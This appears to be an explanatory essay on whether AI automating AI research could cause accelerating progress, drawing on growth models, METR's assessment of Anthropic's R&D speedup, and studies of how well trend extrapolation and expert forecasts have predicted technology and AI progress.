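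Diminishing returns alone don't explain this. Over those 45 years density doubled about 22 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. The number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort is called r, and for chips it was roughly 5, which is high. But better chips automated only part of the work of improving chips. People still had to invent new manufacturing processes and build factories, so doubling chip density increased research effort by much less than a factor of two.

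### When a loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and making the algorithms twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling of cumulative research takes 12 months. The second doubling takes twice as much work as the first. If r is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the second doubling takes 12 months again. If r is 1.4, the workforce has grown 2.6-fold and the second doubling takes about 9 months. If r is 0.7, the workforce has grown 1.6-fold and the second doubling takes almost 15 months.

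| Doubling of cumulative research | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 4.0 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down, and if r is exactly 1, it is exponential. If r is 1.4, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 50 months, which is impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that each round of self-improvement takes time, because a model has to be trained before it can help build the next one, and that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity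 at a finite date.

In practice, AI does only part of the research, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, multiplies r by two other numbers. One is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the other is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the product is x, one unit of progress leads to x more units, those lead to x², and so on. When x is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − x), so a loop with x at 0.5 doubles the pace of progress but raises it no further. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips only if x is above 1. AI can therefore speed up its own development a great deal without starting a runaway process.

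### Is r above one?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examined how much past research effort had improved AI software. Some of the best data come from image recognition, for which Epoch AI had estimated r at about 1.4. They concluded that r could well be above 1, in which case fully automated research would accelerate even without more chips. In later work, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

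The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected leave r just as uncertain. When growth is steady, r is the log rate of algorithmic progress divided by the log growth rate of research effort. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If staff make up a third of the cost of research, total effort has grown about threefold a year. Then r is about 0.8 if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, 1 if they improve threefold, and 2.1 if they improve tenfold. Researchers have published estimates at all three rates. Disagreement over how to measure algorithmic progress therefore leaves it unclear whether the loop could run away.

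This calculation counts chips as part of research effort, so AI that improves itself without more chips needs a higher r for progress to accelerate. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, and by one estimate only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. If experiments count for as much as labour and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only 41%. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 2, and an r of 1.4 would give the results in the table's 0.7 column.

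Eth and Davidson considered this obstacle, along with the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and training, so the same chips could run more experiments and finish training sooner. They thought both obstacles would slow the loop but might well not stop it. Their argument is weaker if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments on the scale of the leading models, because those experiments grow with the models.

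The evidence is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily labour can replace computation at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour replaces computation easily. When they accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found that the two are complements, so extra researchers would soon run short of chips.

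### What AI already contributes

AI has begun to improve the hardware it runs on. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and test them, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a forthcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also made one step in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That step must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not save more than that. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, as AI quickly improves some parts of the process and progress is then held back by the others.

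The broadest measure of AI's role in research comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the trend has to flatten because a share can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

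The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. By Brooks's formula, if that share took people no time and nothing else changed, they would be only 1.35 times as productive. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, measured in points per year on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

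*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

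METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the speedup. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributed the leap made by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research "not AI assistance". So some of the year's fast progress was probably due to people.

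Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

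Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

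Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Some progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers' ideas don't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour must speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold speedup of labour at the start, and perhaps tenfold by now because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

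Cotra's result is very sensitive to METR's estimate and to the share of progress that normally comes from algorithms. If that share is half and the true overall speedup is 1.4, labour needs to be only about 3.2 times as productive, not far from Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter. If the share is only a third, as it appears to be for effective computation, doubling the overall pace of progress would require labour to be 16 times as productive, which is more than even Anthropic's staff report.

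### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. But Naam argues against an explosion on the grounds that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that nobody can yet see a runaway acceleration.

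Naam uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the paper's own calibration gives a much stronger loop than Naam's. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself only if one more point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that it raises productivity by about 9%, so the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports have been too high before, so the real gap may be wider. But they also found that the figure has been rising.

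Dividing the actual strength of the loop by the strength it needs gives x, and x determines how much the loop should speed up algorithmic progress in the long run:

| Estimate | x | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 times as fast |
| Implied if overall progress has doubled for good | 0.6 to 0.75 | 2.5 to 4 times as fast |
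| Self-sustaining loop | above 1 | keeps accelerating |

Larger training runs also make AI better at research, so the true speedup for each value of x would be somewhat greater. Even so, METR's finding is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate if the doubling lasts. The finding doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, since an x of 0.6 would be enough to produce the doubling.

But the doubling may not last. When AI agents suddenly make researchers more productive, progress speeds up at once, then slows again as ideas get harder to find, unless the agents' contribution keeps growing. Cotra writes that AI's help has to grow just to hold the new pace, and Naam likewise writes that better AI may be needed to do so. They disagree about what happens next. Cotra thinks the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

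Naam's claim that progress hasn't accelerated is only partly right. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had left out. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, and human researchers came up with the idea of training models to reason. Faster progress therefore isn't in itself evidence of a strong feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

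The loop could also get stronger quickly as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose r is 1 and AI's share of research effort is 26%, the share that Claude led in August. Then x is about 0.26, and full automation would raise it to 1. By this crude calculation, which leaves out the experiments that need chips, automation alone could make the loop almost four times as strong, which is still short of Naam's five to ten. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and chips, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

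Anthropic's next models will help decide between these views. If AI agents gave research a one-off boost, the company's pace should fall back towards its old rate while staff and chips grow as before. If x is close to 1, the pace should stay high or keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues have also asked AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on people, experiments and running AI agents, which would let outsiders estimate x directly.

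## How well does extending a trend line predict?

For technologies that already improve steadily, extending the trend predicts about as well as more elaborate methods, and sometimes much better than expert models. But the errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. A ten-year forecast of transistor costs based on five years of data would typically miss by a factor of about six. Over the past five years, most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but the boldest overestimated it.

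### Thousands of forecasts about the past

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what followed. For each starting year, they averaged the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of a technology's cost and extended that rate up to 20 years ahead. Doing this for every possible starting year in 53 technologies gave 6,391 forecasts.

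They assumed that log cost follows a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + a random shock

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and K, the yearly noise, is the standard deviation of the shocks. In a random walk, a bad year sets the technology back permanently, whereas costs that scattered around a fixed line would soon return to it. The forecast therefore has to start from the latest cost rather than from a line through all the points. These forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a fixed line, especially over short periods.

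Errors come from two places. Future shocks pile up, which adds t × K² to the expected squared error after t years. The forecaster also gets the drift slightly wrong and repeats that mistake every year, which adds t² × K²/m if the estimate rests on m yearly changes. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years too. Allowing for that, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

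(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

With five years of data and a ten-year horizon this is 2 × (10 + 20) = 60. The square root is 7.7, so the typical error is 7.7 times the yearly noise. The same formula gives these multiples for other cases:

| Years of data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
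| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

For transistors K was 0.24, so the error is 1.86 in logs, a factor of about six either way. Someone who knew the true noise, rather than estimating it from five years of data, would expect a factor of only 3.7. But the squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the formula predicts, because a fast or slow year tends to be followed by another like it. Correcting for this brings the factor back to about six.

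It is easier to predict roughly when a technology will reach some level if it improves quickly. Transistors got about 150 times cheaper in ten years, so a sixfold error in forecasting their cost puts the date off by less than four years. For solar modules, with noise of 0.15 and a log rate of 0.10, the typical ten-year error is smaller, about threefold, but it amounts to more than eleven years of progress.

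Technologies that improve faster also have noisier trends, which widens the range of possible costs. By Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb, a technology that improves at a log rate of 0.05 has noise of about 0.06, and a ten-year forecast from 16 years of data would miss by a factor of about 1.3. At a log rate of 0.5, the noise is about 0.40 and the same forecast would miss by a factor of nearly six.

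Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 years of data, the most that could be tested. Over horizons longer than about 11 years, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast.

The test leaves out the 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, that showed no significant improvement over their whole record. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones these would be. The hindcasts therefore measure how accurate trend lines are for technologies that keep improving, and are much weaker evidence of whether a given technology will keep improving. Expert opinion did not solve this problem for nuclear electricity, since forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

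### Does it help to know how much will be produced?

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 51 technologies to compare Moore's law, which uses only the date, with Wright's law, which uses cumulative production. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying actual future production figures. Its forecasts were still only slightly better, and when one law was too optimistic, the other usually was too.

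Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. Polystyrene output grew erratically, with a standard deviation of 0.36 in its yearly log growth, but the standard deviation for cumulative output was only 0.15. When cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate, Sahal's formula turns Wright's law into Moore's law, so knowing production adds almost nothing to a forecast based on time.

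The hindcasts are less reassuring about AI than they seem. Spending on AI chips can't keep growing by 70% a year for long, and when it slows, forecasts based on the calendar and on computation will diverge. Most of the 51 technologies had no slowdown that sharp during their records, so the hindcasts don't test how badly the calendar forecast would do after one.

### Solar power, where the experts lost

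*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them using economic models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. By 2020 it was about 20% of its 2010 level, compared with 77% in the average projection.

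Extending solar's long-run decline of about 10% a year would have given 35%, which was still too high but much closer. A 2010 forecast by other researchers, based on Wright's law, was also much more accurate than any of the models. However, the modellers called their figures projections, not forecasts, and the figures were more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

One cause of the error was that many models assumed solar costs could never fall below a certain floor. Way and colleagues found no empirical evidence for these floors, and solar costs repeatedly fell below them. Physics can justify a floor, as with the minimum energy needed to make steel, but the modellers had mostly added theirs to stop the models from building solar plants implausibly fast.

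People also remember solar because its trend held. Extending the trend line worked for some disappointing technologies too. Capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, as extending its flat cost trend would have predicted.

### Why S-curves don't settle it

Sceptics often say that a trend line must be the early part of an S-curve. They are nearly always right, but this is little help in forecasting, because the early part contains almost no information about where the curve will bend.

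Suppose a quantity starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every two years. After 6.6 years, an exponential would reach 10% of the ceiling and a logistic curve would reach 9.2%. The logistic curve would be only 8% lower, a gap much smaller than the yearly noise in transistor costs, yet it would reach half its ceiling in about 6.6 more years. If the ceiling were ten times as high, the first 6.6 years of data would look almost the same, but the curve would take another 13 years to reach half its ceiling.

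In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard methods of fitting an S-curve tend to underestimate its ceiling, even when 30% of the curve is visible, and that the estimates vary widely. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons is consistent with this, since AI models had passed its ceiling before the paper came out. Wagenvoort then built a better method from 120 historical records of technologies spreading. Its median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 470. The median is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today.

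This also gives little support to extending the trend line, because data that can't be used to locate the bend can't rule out a bend next year. An S-curve becomes useful for forecasting when the limit is known from another source, as it is for the energy needed to make steel, AI spending as a share of the economy, or scores on a test with a maximum of 100%.

### Who got AI wrong, and by how much

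Some of the predictions people have made about AI for specific dates can now be scored. The superforecasters in the table are people with the best records at predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes, July 2025 | far too low |
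| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 8.6% chance | Yes | far too low |
| Todd, 2025 | Score on FrontierMath (research-level maths), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | at least 62 points too low |
| Todd, 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early | at least 30 points too low |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | at least 10% too low |
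| 421 survey respondents | Score on Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Same respondents | Score on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| *AI 2027* scenario | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10 points too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | METR's 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours in November | about 40% too low |

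The Olympiad figures come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. A smaller contest in 2021 had a similar result, except that the experts did worse than the professional forecasters, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The same few models raised the scores on all four of the 2022 tournament's AI questions, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four.

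Forecasters in the tournament were sometimes too optimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy for the algorithm because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur.

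Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd argues for short timelines and chose which forecasts to review, but the outcomes are public numbers, and Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

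Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also judged test scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer.

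When a score can't exceed 100%, it makes sense to extrapolate its odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. On FrontierMath, this can predict well, but the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, a 33-fold increase in the odds. Extending that line for nine months gives 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. However, OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% in December 2024. A line starting there has the odds only doubling in a year, and gives 54%.

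METR's time horizons raise the same problem of where to start the line. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 imply very different horizons for a year after that release:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
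| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 88 hours |

METR's November figure of about 40 hours, or one working week, falls between the last two. The forecast from the longest record was the furthest below it, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts for ordinary technologies. Their method assumes a constant rate of improvement, but AI's rate had changed.

The long-run trend in METR's time horizons pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra publicly forecast 24 hours, with 40 hours at the 80th percentile. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours, half the forecast with ten months left, and in March Cotra guessed over 100 hours instead. With less than a month of the year left, the January forecast looks too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March one too high by a factor of at least 2.5, although the comparison is rough because METR has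 changed its tasks in the meantime.

### The forecasts that ran ahead

The *AI 2027* scenario is the best-documented case of over-prediction, because its creators graded it themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. A later regrading in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) found that the pace had since risen to 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

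Other bold predictions failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the following year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, McLau was about nine months early. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

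Accuracy also depends on what people are forecasting. The 421 respondents in the table were mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that they were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a set of machine-learning research tasks, but much worse at predicting AI's effects on the wider world. They expected the leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, and about 0.6% did. So far, there is some reason to trust people who extend benchmark trends when they forecast benchmarks, but less when they forecast anything else.

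Another test was predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the forecaster Nate Silver thought this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Cowen's estimate was about right. On the institute's own benchmark, AI was level with superforecasters in May 2026 on questions drawn from public data, and an AI system has since overtaken them on questions from prediction markets (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports a tournament with live opponents in which ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily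 be due to chance.

These tests cover one to four years, but the most important disputes are about longer periods. The median expert estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose estimates deserve trust. The 2022 tournament was partly meant to help by checking whether the people who did best on short-run questions also held distinctive views about long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero.
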